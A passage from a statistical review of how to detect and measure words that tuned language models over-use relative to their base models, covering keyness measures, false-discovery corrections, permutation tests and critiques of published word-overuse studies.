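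Text dispersion uses even less information, only the share of texts that contain the word. That share is 8 out of 10 for the target and 5 out of 10 for the reference, a difference of .30. Egbert and Biber, in *Incorporating text dispersion into keyword analyses*, argue that ordinary keywords are often frequent in a corpus without being widespread in it, and so don't represent it well. Their measure, text dispersion keyness, applies the G² formula to numbers of texts instead of tokens. With observed counts of 8, 5, 2 and 5, and expected counts of 6.5, 6.5, 3.5 and 3.5, it comes to 2.0, well below the threshold of 3.84.

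Sönning gives these p-values for the example:

| Test | Unit | Sample size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | Token | 40,000 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| G² | Token | 40,000 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| t-test on the texts' rates | Text | 20 | .025 |
| Wilcoxon rank-sum | Text | 20 | .022 |
| Text dispersion keyness | Text | 20 | .155 |

The p-value in the last row is high because the test reduces every text to a yes or no, so it treats a text with 36 occurrences the same as one with two. That loses too much information with only ten texts on each side, though it usually wouldn't with thousands of answers.

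Evert tries to combine evidence and size in a single number, the conservative log ratio. He calculates a confidence interval for the rate ratio and takes the logarithm of the end nearer to 1, or scores the word zero if the interval includes 1. For the pooled counts, a 95% interval starts at about 3.7, so if tokens were independent, one could say the word is at least 3.7 times as frequent in the target. Evert also widens the interval to allow for the number of words tested and recommends using document counts where suitable. With document counts of 8 and 5, the interval includes 1, so the score is zero.

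### How well the measures rank words

To find out which measures work best in practice, Sönning tested 32 of them on one task, finding the verbs typical of academic writing. The target texts were research articles from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, and the reference texts were fiction from the same corpus. Sönning divided the texts into 100 samples, each with about 260 articles and 260 pieces of fiction, and used every measure to rank the same 700 verbs in each sample. Magali Paquot's established list of academic vocabulary contained 223 of these verbs.

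Sönning judges the quality of a ranking by its coverage, which is the share of the 223 listed verbs that a measure placed in its own top 223. A random order would score about .32. Reliability is roughly the average correlation between a measure's rankings of the verbs in different samples, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

The rank-sum test and the probability of superiority had a median coverage of .75 and a reliability of .93, the highest of any measure. The difference in text dispersion was almost identical, at .75 and .92. G² had only .48 and .81, probably in part because it doesn't distinguish widespread words from ones that a few texts repeat. A measure based on information theory had the lowest coverage, .30, which is no better than the result of shuffling the verbs.

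Some results surprised Sönning. The rate difference did better than the rate ratio, perhaps because it also reflects how common a word is, and common verbs are more likely to be on a list for students. The pooled versions of both measures also did better than versions that averaged the rates of individual texts, possibly because a plain average gives short texts, whose rates are noisy, as much weight as long ones. So pooling tokens is fine for estimating a rate, but computing a p-value from the pooled counts is a problem.

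This is good support for the rank-sum test and text dispersion, but the reference list may have favoured them. Paquot compiled it using both frequency and dispersion, and Sönning concedes that this could favour measures that reflect more than one aspect of keyness. The comparison also covered only verbs, in texts averaging about 5,000 words.

Chatbot answers are usually much shorter, which affects some of these measures. The continuations in Juzek and Ward's study averaged about 230 words. If "underscore" never occurred more than once in a continuation, it was in about 2.8% of the instruct model's texts and 0.1% of the base model's. Nearly all pairs of texts would then be ties at zero, and the probability of superiority would be only about .51, even though the word had become 29 times as common. With thousands of texts, the rank-sum test could still detect the difference. But .51 looks like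 no effect, and a ranking by probability of superiority would put "underscore" below many common words that had changed much less in relative terms.

### One score or several

Gries (2021), in *A new approach to (key) keywords analysis*, welcomes using dispersion but thinks text dispersion is too coarse. For example, a word that occurs six times in a corpus of ten unequal parts could occur twice in each of the three largest parts, or four times in one small part and once in each of two others. Either way, it occurs in three of the ten parts, though the first pattern is clearly more even.

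Gries prefers a measure called DP, for "deviation of proportions". Each part of the corpus has a share of all the tokens and a share of the word's occurrences, and DP is half the sum of the gaps between these two shares. It is 0 for a perfectly even spread and close to 1 for a word confined to one small part. In Sönning's target corpus, DP is .40, meaning that 40% of the occurrences would have to move to other texts to make the spread even. In the reference corpus, DP is .53.

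Gries's larger objection is to combining different kinds of information in one score. In the spoken part of the British National Corpus, "pull" occurs 750 times with a DP of .50, and "chairman" 1,939 times with a DP of .81. Multiplying each frequency by 1 − DP gives similar scores, 375 and 368, even though "chairman" is more than twice as frequent and much more concentrated. G² has a similar problem because it combines how common a word is with how strongly it is associated with the target corpus, and the balance between the two depends on the sizes of the corpora being compared.

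A later paper, *Not just frequency* (Gries, 2025), proposes computing three separate scores for each word. Frequency is how common the word is in the target corpus. Association is how unevenly its occurrences are divided between the target and reference corpora, given their sizes. Dispersion is how evenly it is spread in the target, minus how evenly it is spread in the reference. Gries tried this on the Brown corpus of American English, with learned writing as the target and everything else as the reference. Thousands of words, including "brucellosis" and "cardiomegaly", had a perfect association score because they occurred only in learned texts. Words with high dispersion scores included "results", "method" and "therefore", which are useful in any subject. The top 50 words by G² included "staining" and "bronchial", each of which occurred in only one file. Gries judged these lists by eye,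 without an independent standard like Paquot's list, but the single-file words are hard to defend as typical of learned writing.

The case for separate scores is even stronger for tuned models. Someone has to combine the scores to give a student one list of words to learn, but a researcher studying what tuning did doesn't need a single list. A word that became slightly more common in every answer also needs a different explanation from one that a few answers now repeat constantly.

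Ranking by G² is still reasonable when the aim is to find what stands out in a particular text. A critic studying one novel has a single target text, so there is no variation between target texts to estimate. Readers are likely to notice words that are frequent in the novel and much rarer elsewhere, and G² ranks these words highest. A character's name, such as "Matilda", is a correct result here. Some linguists also check the BIC score, which is G² minus the natural logarithm of the total number of tokens, so a word in a larger corpus needs a higher G² to reach the same score. In Sönning's example, BIC is 85.3 − 10.6, or about 75, and anything above 10 counts as very strong evidence. But BIC, like G², assumes that tokens are independent, and neither score shows whether another sample of texts would give the same result.

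### Choosing a measure for a tuned model

To check whether a word's rate really changed, a researcher should test whole answers, with the rank-sum test or by shuffling. Both checkpoints normally answer the same prompts, so it is better still to keep the answers in pairs and randomly swap the two labels within each pair. This prevents differences between prompts from hiding a change in the model. Testing thousands of words also requires correcting the p-values for the number of tests. Mildenberger recommends using significance only to decide which words stay on the list, and then ranking them by the size of the change.

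The rate ratio is the best measure of how strongly tuning changed a habit relative to where it started. If answers keep the same average length, it is also the fold change in the theory of preference tuning. It favours rare words, so it needs a significance filter and a stated method of smoothing. The log-odds z-score is a useful alternative for exploring a long list of words, but it is not a valid significance test.

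The rate difference shows how much of the text changed, and it tends to be larger for common words. An extra 121 occurrences of "underscore" per million words is about one in every 8,300 words, so someone reading a single 230-word answer will probably not see any of them. A small relative change in the frequency of "the" or of commas can affect far more of the text, though few readers would notice it.

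Text dispersion is the share of answers that contain a word, which is probably closest to what users mean when they complain that a chatbot "always" uses it. But dispersion rises with answer length. A word that occurs at random once per thousand words will appear in about 18% of 200-word answers and 33% of 400-word answers. If tuning doubles answer length, the word will seem to have spread even though its rate hasn't changed, so researchers should compare extracts of equal length, such as the first 200 words of each answer.

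## How many of the flagged words are there by chance?

Suppose a study compares how often each of 20,000 lemmas appears in the answers of two checkpoints, and flags every lemma with a p-value below 0.05. Even if training changed nothing, the study would flag about 5% of them, or about 1,000 lemmas, by chance. These would be more than enough to fill a table of over-used words, and a reader could probably think of a theory to explain them.

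### Correcting for many tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/20,000, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. The chance that even one unchanged lemma passes is then at most 5%. The correction makes sense if a paper's conclusion depends on a single word, but it misses many lemmas that did change.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the share of false findings instead. If a study reports R findings and V of them are false, the false discovery rate is the average of V/R over imaginary repetitions of the study, with V/R counted as zero when there are no findings. Their procedure starts from m p-values and a target rate q:

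1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th p-value with i × q/m.
3. Find the largest i whose p-value is at or below this threshold. Accept that finding and every finding with a smaller p-value.

Their example is a trial that compared two treatments for heart attacks on 15 outcomes. With q = 0.05, the nine smallest p-values and their thresholds are:

| i | p-value | i × 0.05/15 |
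|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0167 |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 0.0200 |
| 7 | 0.0298 | 0.0233 |
| 8 | 0.0344 | 0.0267 |
| 9 | 0.0459 | 0.0300 |

All nine would pass without a correction. Bonferroni accepts three, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure adds a fourth, lower mortality. Because step 3 uses the largest i, a p-value can pass even if it misses its own threshold. For example, if the fourth and fifth p-values had been 0.014 and 0.016, both would have passed.

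To see why this works, suppose the procedure flags 400 of the 20,000 lemmas. The threshold for the 400th lemma is 400 × 0.05/20,000, or 0.001. At that threshold, about 20 unchanged lemmas would pass by chance, which is 5% of the 400 flagged.

The 5% applies only to the whole list. If a researcher picks out the ten flagged adjectives that fit a theory, the share of false findings among those ten could be much higher. The correction also has to cover every test the researcher ran. A researcher who compares all six pairs of four checkpoints has run 120,000 tests, even if they report only one pair, so *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, corrects across all the comparisons, not just those a user might want to report.

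### Words that rise together

Benjamini and Hochberg's proof assumed independent tests, but tests of different words are not independent. If one checkpoint's sample happens to contain more formal answers, "moreover", "thus" and "underscore" will probably all appear more often in it.

*The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) proves that the procedure still works under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a higher score for one unchanged word must never make high scores for the others less likely. Word counts may not meet this condition, since formal words tend to replace informal ones. For all other kinds of dependence, the paper divides q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. With 20,000 lemmas this sum is about 10.5, so a target of 5% becomes 0.48%. In the heart attack trial the sum is 3.3, and the finding on mortality no longer passes.

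Even a valid correction can mislead about a single study, because it controls the average share of false findings across many studies. Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to biological data in which no real differences existed, such as measurements with shuffled group labels. It flagged nothing in over 95% of the datasets. But in the rest it sometimes flagged a fifth of all the features, and in data on metabolites up to about 85%. In one such dataset that the researchers examined more closely, the false findings were highly correlated with each other.

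Hundreds of words can all be flagged by chance if they tend to occur together. Benjamini and Yekutieli's version produced fewer and smaller bursts of false findings in these data, but it missed more real differences.

### When every test is wrong

These corrections assume that the p-values are right. Lijffijt and colleagues checked this on data with no true differences. They took the first 2,000 words of each fiction text in the British National Corpus, randomly assigned 200 texts to each of two groups, and compared the frequencies of 3,302 words. They repeated this 500 times. A sound test should give a p-value below 0.05 in about 5% of the splits, below 0.01 in about 1%, and so on.

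Chi-square failed this check for 57.6% of the words and G² for 65%, including some of the most frequent and evenly spread ones. The t-test, the rank-sum test and a bootstrap over texts failed for only 3.6% to 4.8%, all rare or unevenly spread. The clustering of words within texts caused the high failure rates of chi-square and G². When the researchers randomly assigned individual words instead of whole texts, which removes the clustering, chi-square no longer gave too many low p-values for any word, and G² did so for only 3.9%.

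A strict threshold does not make up for this. In *Inadequacy of the chi-squared test to examine vocabulary differences between corpora*, Bestgen re-examined a study that compared English from five countries. The study used a Bonferroni threshold of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which should produce a false finding in only one study out of a thousand. Bestgen shuffled the texts among the five corpora 10,000 times, so only about ten shuffles should have flagged any words. All 10,000 did, with an average of 170 words each, even after a filter removed unevenly spread words. Without the filter, the average was 577. An even stricter threshold restored the intended error rate, but it kept only 31 of the more than 1,000 words flagged in the real data and failed to flag "color" and "behavior" as typical of American English.

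Lijffijt and colleagues also show how such errors can lead to false theories. When they compared fiction by men and by women, 53 very common words remained significant after a false discovery correction with the chi-square test but not with the bootstrap test. Men seemed to over-use "back", "down", "out" and "up", and the researchers warn that one could mistake this for evidence of men's interest in spatial orientation.

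### Testing by prompt

In a study of tuned models, a prompt together with all its answers corresponds to one text. Suppose a checkpoint writes ten answers to each of 100 prompts, and the counts of a word in two answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the average count is then 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, times what it would be if the answers were independent, so the 1,000 answers estimate the average about as precisely as 270 independent ones would. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for a clustered standard error, which accounts for this correlation by adding the covariance between answers in the same cluster, here a prompt.

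A paired permutation test avoids the need for a formula:

1. Calculate the difference between the two checkpoints' rates for each word.
2. Toss a coin for each prompt. If it lands heads, swap the two models' answers, as if each had written the other's. If each model wrote several answers to the prompt, swap them all together.
3. Recalculate the difference for each word.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the difference is at least as large as the real one in either direction, counting the real data as one of the shuffles.

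If the two checkpoints answer the same way, the labels on their answers are interchangeable, so the real data should look like a typical shuffle of those labels.

In a hypothetical example, an earlier and a later checkpoint answer the same six prompts, and all the answers are the same length. The later checkpoint uses a given word 3, 1, 2, 0, 4 and −1 more times than the earlier one, a total of 9. Swapping the two answers to a prompt reverses the sign of that prompt's difference. Of the 64 combinations of swaps, 12 give a total of at least 9 or at most −9, so the p-value is 12/64, or 0.19. With only five nonzero differences, the p-value could not have been below 0.06, even if all five had been positive.

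To pass the Bonferroni threshold for 20,000 lemmas, a word's count would have to differ in at least 20 prompts, even if every difference were in the same direction. Rarer words cannot pass, so a researcher can remove them before testing and have fewer tests to correct for. The words to remove can be chosen by their combined total in both checkpoints, because that total doesn't depend on which checkpoint used them more.

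The number of shuffles also limits what the procedure can detect. With 10,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001, which is the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold for the 40th of 20,000 lemmas. The procedure will therefore flag either at least 40 lemmas or none, and would miss a change that affected only a few words. Bestgen calculates that reaching a threshold of 2 × 10⁻⁹ would take more than 500 million shuffles.

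Swapping whole answers also preserves which words occur together. A researcher can count the words that pass a given threshold in each shuffle to find out how often many false findings would occur at once.

Comparing answers to the same prompt makes a test more sensitive as well. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the variance of a model's score into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance between answers to one question

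When two models answer the same questions, pairing their answers by question cancels much of the variance between questions. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the remaining variance. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 percentage points for a significant result without pairing or averaging, by 8 with pairing alone, and by 2 to 4 with both. These figures are for answers marked right or wrong, and the gains for word counts could be larger or smaller.

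The permutation test shows whether a word's rate changed, and a bootstrap over prompts shows how precisely the study measured the change. From a study with 1,000 prompts, the researcher draws 1,000 at random with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all. Each drawn prompt brings all its answers from both checkpoints. The researcher recalculates the rate ratio, repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The bootstrap works badly for words that occur in very few prompts. If a word occurs in only three, about 5% of the samples of 1,000 will not contain it.

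### Real but trivial differences

Even a sound test can flag far too many words when there is enough text, because tiny differences become significant. Kilgarriff (2005), in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, argues that the null hypothesis, the assumption of no difference, is never exactly true of language, so a test with enough data will almost always reject it. Kilgarriff compares this to shopping. People who buy cat food have no obvious reason to be more or less likely to buy shoe polish, but the weather, the day of the week or the shopper's income could link the two purchases slightly, and data from a billion shopping trips would probably reveal the link.

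In Kilgarriff's experiment, two random halves of a collection of 820 long texts differed enormously by chi-square. For the ten most common words, the quantity that should have averaged 0.5 averaged 18.8. This supports the argument less well than it seems to, because Kilgarriff's test used the wrong unit. Lijffijt and colleagues got sound results from random splits once they compared whole texts.

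The argument is still good, and it applies especially well to checkpoints. Tuning usually adjusts the weights that produce every word, so it would be surprising if any word kept exactly the same probability. With enough prompts, a sound test would flag nearly the whole vocabulary, and the list would be useless even though almost none of the findings would be false.

Suppose each checkpoint's output contains 20 million words, and "the" makes up 5% of the earlier checkpoint's words, or 50,000 per million. If words were independent of one another, a rise to 50,140 per million would be statistically significant, though it amounts to one extra "the" in about 7,000 words. Even if clustering tripled the standard error, a 1% rise, to 50,500 per million, would still be significant.

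Koplenig (2019) argues that corpus linguists should abandon significance tests because their corpora do not meet the assumptions needed to draw conclusions about a whole language. This objection only partly applies to model outputs, because researchers sample the answers at random from the model's own probabilities but usually don't choose the prompts at random. A low p-value therefore supports a conclusion about prompts similar to those in the study, but that conclusion may not hold for what users ask.

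A better response to trivial differences is to decide before the analysis how large a change must be to matter. Sönning suggests that a verb typical of academic writing should be at least twice as frequent in the target corpus as in the reference corpus and occur at least once per 10,000 words. With a minimum ratio of 2, a bootstrap interval from 2.3 to 4.1 would show over-use large enough to matter. An interval from 1.1 to 1.4 would show a real change too small to matter, and one from 0.8 to 3.5 would be inconclusive.

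A high p-value does not prove that nothing changed, so a claim that DPO did not change a word's frequency needs a limit on how large an undetected change could be. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a method for measuring how fine-tuning shifts a model's behaviour that includes such a limit when it detects no shift.

### Why the top of the list exaggerates

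The words at the top of a ranked list usually changed less than their estimates suggest. If tuning exactly doubled the frequency of 1,000 words, and the estimate of each word's base-2 log ratio had a standard error of 0.5, the largest estimate would typically be about 3.2 standard errors too high, at around 2.6 instead of the true value of 1. The top word would then seem to have become six times as frequent. This happens because ranking picks out the words whose random errors were large and positive. A significance filter has a similar effect, since a word with a small true change may pass only if the study overestimates it. Benjamini and Hochberg mention the same problem in medicine, where reports that overlook multiple testing tend to exaggerate the differences between treatments.

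The remedy is to split the prompts at random, using one half to choose the words and the other to estimate how much their use changed. Errors in the second half don't affect which words are chosen, so they are as likely to be negative as positive. All answers to a prompt should go in the same half, because a prompt that happens to favour a word would otherwise affect both halves. Halving the data makes standard errors about 40% larger.

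Since models can always answer more questions, researchers can also write new prompts instead of splitting the old ones. Kaplan first tried questions on seven aspects of behaviour and saw the clearest shifts in two, self-interest and acceptance of human oversight. Kaplan then wrote new questions for these two and reported only the results from the new questions. Neither splitting the prompts nor writing new ones accounts for variation between training runs, because the first and second sets of prompts test the same two checkpoints.

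### The noise floor

A good way to check the whole analysis is to run it on two samples from the same checkpoint, with the same prompts, sample sizes, text cleaning and corrections as in the real comparison. Kaplan calls this a null test. Any word it flags is a false finding, and the number it typically flags is the study's noise floor. If the real comparison flags 400 words and null tests typically flag 60, about 15% of the 400 may be false, regardless of the error rate the correction was supposed to guarantee.

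One null test is not enough, because Kanduri and colleagues' results suggest that most null tests will flag nothing even if an occasional one would flag hundreds of words. A researcher with 20 answers to each prompt can repeat the test many times by dividing the answers into two sets of ten in different ways.

The noise floor is useful for other measurements too. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models to name one member of each of 96 categories, such as trees or tools, in a single word. Most models answered each prompt eight times. To check whether answers had drifted over time, Parikh compared 41 of the models' answers from July with their answers from September and October. The two sets differed by an average of 0.031 bits per category on a standard measure of distance between distributions. Two random halves of the same data differed by 0.028 bits by chance alone,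 so the models had hardly drifted.

A null test cannot detect a problem that arises only when the checkpoints differ, such as a prompt format that suits one better than the other.

### A wrong null hypothesis

A result can also survive a correction because the null hypothesis was a poor description of "nothing interesting". Parikh's census is a clear example. Parikh looked for pairs of models with a special affinity, meaning that they gave the same unusual answers more often than expected. The 105 models form 5,460 pairs, and Parikh used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a target rate of 5%.

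A comparison with randomly chosen partners flagged 259 pairs. But two models that both tend to avoid the most popular answer will share unusual answers more often than a random pair, even if they have nothing else in common. When Parikh accounted for this tendency, the test flagged 515 pairs, led by models from the same family, such as Hermes 3 and Hermes 4. Models also differ in how obscure their answers are when they avoid the most popular one. Claude Opus 4.5 usually gave the second or third most popular answer, while Phi-4 usually gave something rarer. When Parikh accounted for both tendencies, the test flagged none of the 5,460 pairs.

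The correction could not have prevented this, because it deals only with chance and the two tendencies were real.

Parikh cautions that the final zero doesn't rule out an affinity between some pairs. Two models share so few rare answers over 96 categories that the test had little power to detect one. A test that pooled the pairs by family did find evidence of affinity. For 56 of the 93 models with relatives in the census, the most similar model was a relative, compared with about 43 expected from the two tendencies alone.

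If tuning makes answers more formal, hundreds of formal words will become more frequent, and a correction for multiple comparisons will rightly keep them on the list. But if the question is whether tuning favoured "underscore" in particular, the null hypothesis should be that it rose as much as similar words did, such as words that were equally common before tuning and equally concentrated in formal answers. There may be few such words, though, and a test with so little data could easily miss a real effect.

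## Which words and constructions do tuned models use more than their base models?

In scientific text, tuned models use words such as "nuanced", "underscore" and "furthermore" more often than their base models do. They also tend to write denser sentences with more nouns. Nearly all of this evidence comes from base–instruct pairs, so it shows the combined effect of every tuning stage. Some of the most striking figures are based on very few occurrences.

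### Llama's continuations of scientific abstracts

Juzek and Ward (2025) compared the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 and found 814 lemmas that the instruct model used significantly more often. The table shows some with the largest relative increases. The rates per million words are as published, and the counts are the whole numbers that fit those rates and the published percentages.

| Lemma | Base rate | Instruct rate | Implied counts |
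|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced (adjective) | 0.6 | 51.4 | 1 → 91 |
| nuance (verb) | 0.6 | 39.0 | 1 → 69 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4 → 211 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 | 2 → 71 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 | 4 → 139 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 7 → 221 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 1 → 29 |
| theanine | 0.6 | 10.7 | 1 → 19 |
| necessitate | 0.6 | 9.6 | 1 → 17 |

The first two rows are probably the same word, "nuanced". The software that labelled parts of speech seems to have treated it sometimes as an adjective and sometimes as a form of a verb "to nuance".

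Of the 19 lemmas the paper lists, 14 have a base rate of 0.6 per million, which is apparently a single occurrence. Since no listed lemma has a base rate of zero, it could also be a zero count that the researchers changed to one to avoid an infinite ratio. Either way, the percentage increases are much less precise than they look. The adjective "nuanced" increased by 8,342%, or about 84-fold. With counts of 1 and 91, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 15-fold to more than 3,000-fold, even if every word were an independent draw. The word clearly became more common, but the data are too sparse to tell whether it increased more than "underscore" did.

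Some entries look like the subjects of particular abstracts. One is "theanine", a compound found in tea, and it is hard to see why tuning would favour it. Juzek and Ward explain "radar" this way, noting that several of the abstracts they used as prompts discuss radar and that the instruct model mentioned it in its continuations while the base model did not. This may reflect a real difference in how closely the models stayed on topic, but it isn't a preference for the word "radar".

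The study used chi-square tests on pooled word counts, which exaggerate the evidence for words that cluster in a few texts. It reports neither a correction for multiple tests nor the number of lemmas tested, so readers cannot estimate how many of the 814 are false positives. The counts for "necessitate", 1 and 17, give a p-value of about 0.0003, which would fail a Bonferroni correction for 20,000 lemmas. "Underscore", "firstly" and "generalizability" would almost certainly pass any reasonable correction.

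Juzek and Ward also compared the instruct model's text with the real second halves of the abstracts, and found that the model used 813 of the 814 lemmas significantly more often than the human authors did. This rules out the explanation that the words made the list only because the base model used them too rarely. But it doesn't confirm the list independently, because both comparisons use the same sample of instruct text. If one continuation happened to repeat "theanine" many times, the word's frequency would probably exceed both the base model's rate and the human rate. Earlier research on AI-written text provides better support, since 28 of the 32 over-used words it had identified were also on the new list.

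### Do raters prefer texts with these words?

If preference tuning made these words more common, people who rate answers should tend to prefer texts that contain them. Juzek and Ward have tested this twice and got different results.

To build a list of suspect words for their first experiment, Juzek and Ward (2024) looked for words that became much more frequent between 2020 and 2024 in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. They removed words whose rise had an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", and kept the ones that ChatGPT also over-used. This left 21 word forms, including "delves", "intricate" and "underscores". ChatGPT then wrote two versions of each of 30 abstracts, one with at least three of these words and one with none.

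Participants in India gave 607 usable ratings of these pairs. They slightly preferred the versions without the words, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.174). Raters chose the version without the words about 58% of the time in the half of the pairs where the other version had "delve" in its first sentence, and were almost evenly split on the rest. Juzek and Ward suspected that some raters already associated "delve" with AI, and that forcing ChatGPT to use particular words had made the abstracts worse.

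In the second experiment, from the 2025 study, Llama's instruct model wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from a list of keywords, with no words forced into the text. The researchers discarded versions that were too short, too long, or contained any of the 21 words from the earlier study. They scored each remaining version by adding up the percentage increase in each word's use from the base model to the instruct model, then dividing the total by 1,000. For the 30 abstracts with the largest gap between the highest and lowest scores, raters saw those two versions side by side.

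Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters. They excluded 187 of them for failing attention checks, answering too fast or completing too few items. The other 213 gave 4,039 ratings and chose the high-scoring version 52.4% of the time.

This is significant in a chi-square test (p < 0.01), but the test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent. Ratings of the same pair are not independent, because one version may be better written. The researchers also fitted a model that allows for differences between pairs and between participants, and they report a z-score of 33.2 for its average of 0.524. That z-score only shows that the average differs from zero, while the relevant comparison is with 0.5, or chance. The same figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the average is only 1.5 standard errors above 0.5. The evidence for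 a preference is therefore weak (p ≈ 0.13).

The result for "nuanced" also fits the theory poorly. This word had the largest increase, and a single use adds 8.3 to a version's score, more than the average total of 7.2 for the high-scoring versions. Yet raters chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out to raters, as "delve" may have. They noticed this pattern only after collecting the data, so it needs a separate test.

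A weak preference could still have a large effect in training, so the small size of the measured preference is not a reason to reject the theory. In the Bradley–Terry model, a preference of 52.4% corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.10. With β = 0.05, the ideal solution for preference tuning would multiply the odds of the preferred version over the other by almost seven. The bigger problem is that the versions differed in more than the flagged words, so raters may have responded to something else. The experiment also does not test "delve" or "underscores", because the researchers had removed every version that contained them.

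### Two scores for over-used words

Juzek and colleagues later compared base and instruct models of 4 to 8 billion parameters from six families. The models continued 42,000 PubMed abstracts from 2012 to 2021, all predating ChatGPT's release. The study avoids several problems of the earlier word list by counting how many texts contain a word instead of how often the word occurs.

Its basic measure is windowed prevalence. From each continuation, a program takes a 50-token window and records only whether a lemma appears in it. The window starts at the same relative position in the human, base and instruct versions. Repetition within one continuation and differences in length therefore don't affect the count. If c of the R windows contain the lemma, its smoothed prevalence is (c + ½)/(R + 1).

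The Lexical Alignment Score is a lemma's prevalence in a model's text minus its prevalence in human text. A lemma that appears in 18% of the model's windows and 10% of the human ones has a score of 8 percentage points. A negative score means that the model uses the lemma less often than humans do.

The Triangulated Preference Shift also takes the base model into account. Let H, B and I be a lemma's prevalence in the human, base and instruct text. The score is

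min(I − H, I − B) − max(0, B − H)

In the paper's example, H is 10%, B is 12% and I is 20%. The instruct model exceeds the human authors by 10 points and the base model by 8. The score is the smaller gap, 8, minus the 2 points by which the base model already exceeded the human authors, which gives 6.

This is not the size of the change, since the lemma rose by 8 points between the base and instruct models. Subtracting the base model's rate had already removed its 2 points of over-use, and the second term removes them again. The score equals the change only if the base model uses the lemma exactly as often as people do. Otherwise it is smaller, as three invented cases show alongside the paper's example:

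| Human | Base | Instruct | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 20% | 8 | 6 |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 4% | 12% | 8 | 2 |
| 10% | 18% | 20% | 2 | −6 |

The first and third lemmas changed by the same amount, but one scores three times as high as the other. The score is useful for finding words whose new overuse people would notice. To measure how much tuning changed a word's use, a researcher should report I − B.

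The lemmas with the highest preference shift, averaged over the six families, were mostly function words, led by "to" before a verb (13.0 points), "these" (11.2) and "this" (8.5). The content words with the highest shifts included "furthermore" (7.5), "research" (7.0), "additionally" (6.5), "highlight" (5.7) and "crucial" (5.2). Chance cannot plausibly explain shifts this large, because with about 42,000 windows, the standard error of a difference between two prevalences near 10% is only about 0.2 points.

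This list has little in common with the earlier one because it ranks by difference instead of ratio. At the rate Juzek and Ward measured, "nuanced" would appear in about 0.3% of 50-token windows, so its score could not exceed about 0.3 points. Juzek and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are less sensitive to rare words with large relative increases, and suggest using ratios to find them.

"Suggest" has the third-highest Lexical Alignment Score among the instruct models, at 9.3 points, but the base models over-use it even more, by 9.6 points. A study that compared only chatbots with people would probably have listed the word as a product of tuning.

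### Differences between model families

Juzek and colleagues score a whole text by squaring each word's Lexical Alignment Score, averaging the squares and taking the square root. A lower result is supposed to mean a closer match to human usage. Human text still scores above zero, because it also contains the words that models overuse or underuse. On an additional 8,400 abstracts, the human text scored 0.0304.

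The last column of the table below comes from *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias* (Ming, Hernandez and Juzek, 2026), a companion study of the same six model families. The column shows the preference shift in the instruct model's text divided by the preference shift in the base model's text, again calculated over all the words.

| Family | Base alignment | Instruct alignment | Shift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
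| Falcon 3 | 0.0346 | 0.0306 | 1.73 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.0332 | 0.0326 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.0331 | 0.0338 | 1.19 |
| Mistral | 0.0333 | 0.0320 | above 1 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.0345 | 0.0317 | 1.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.0329 | 0.0304 | above 1 |

In five of the six families, the instruct model was closer to human usage than the base model was. The base models in the study over-used "result", "that", "also" and "significantly", perhaps partly because the researchers always picked the most likely next token.

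When only content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) were counted, the instruct model was further from human usage than the base model in four of the six families. In the other two it was still closer, but by a smaller margin than when all words were counted. So tuning seems to bring common grammatical words closer to human rates while making the more noticeable vocabulary less human, a difference that a single score for all words doesn't show.

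The shift ratio is above 1 in every family, which Ming and colleagues interpret as a consistent effect of preference learning. But the way the ratio is defined almost guarantees this result. A word has a positive preference shift only if the instruct model uses it more than the base model does, so the instruct model's text will contain more of these words. The differences between families, such as Falcon's 1.73 and Llama's 1.19, are more informative.

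The companion study also found that, within most word classes and model families, the instruct models used a larger share of English words of French or Latin origin, such as "enhance", than the base models did. These Romance words often sound more formal than Germanic ones. Ming and colleagues suggest that tuning may move models towards a "language of prestige", though they call this only one possible interpretation. Llama was an exception. Its Romance share rose among nouns and among adverbs but fell overall, because nouns and adverbs made up less of the instruct model's text.

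### The claim to isolate preference learning

According to the published abstract of the companion study, the Triangulated Preference Shift can "isolate shifts induced specifically by preference learning". But Ming and colleagues write in their limitations section that the score cannot "disentangle instruction tuning from preference optimization".

The two statements are compatible only because the paper uses "preference learning" to mean all training after pretraining that aims to bring a model into line with human expectations, including SFT. In that sense, the score separates the effects of tuning from those of pretraining. But most readers would take "preference learning" to mean RLHF or DPO, and the score doesn't separate their effects from those of SFT.

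### Grammar

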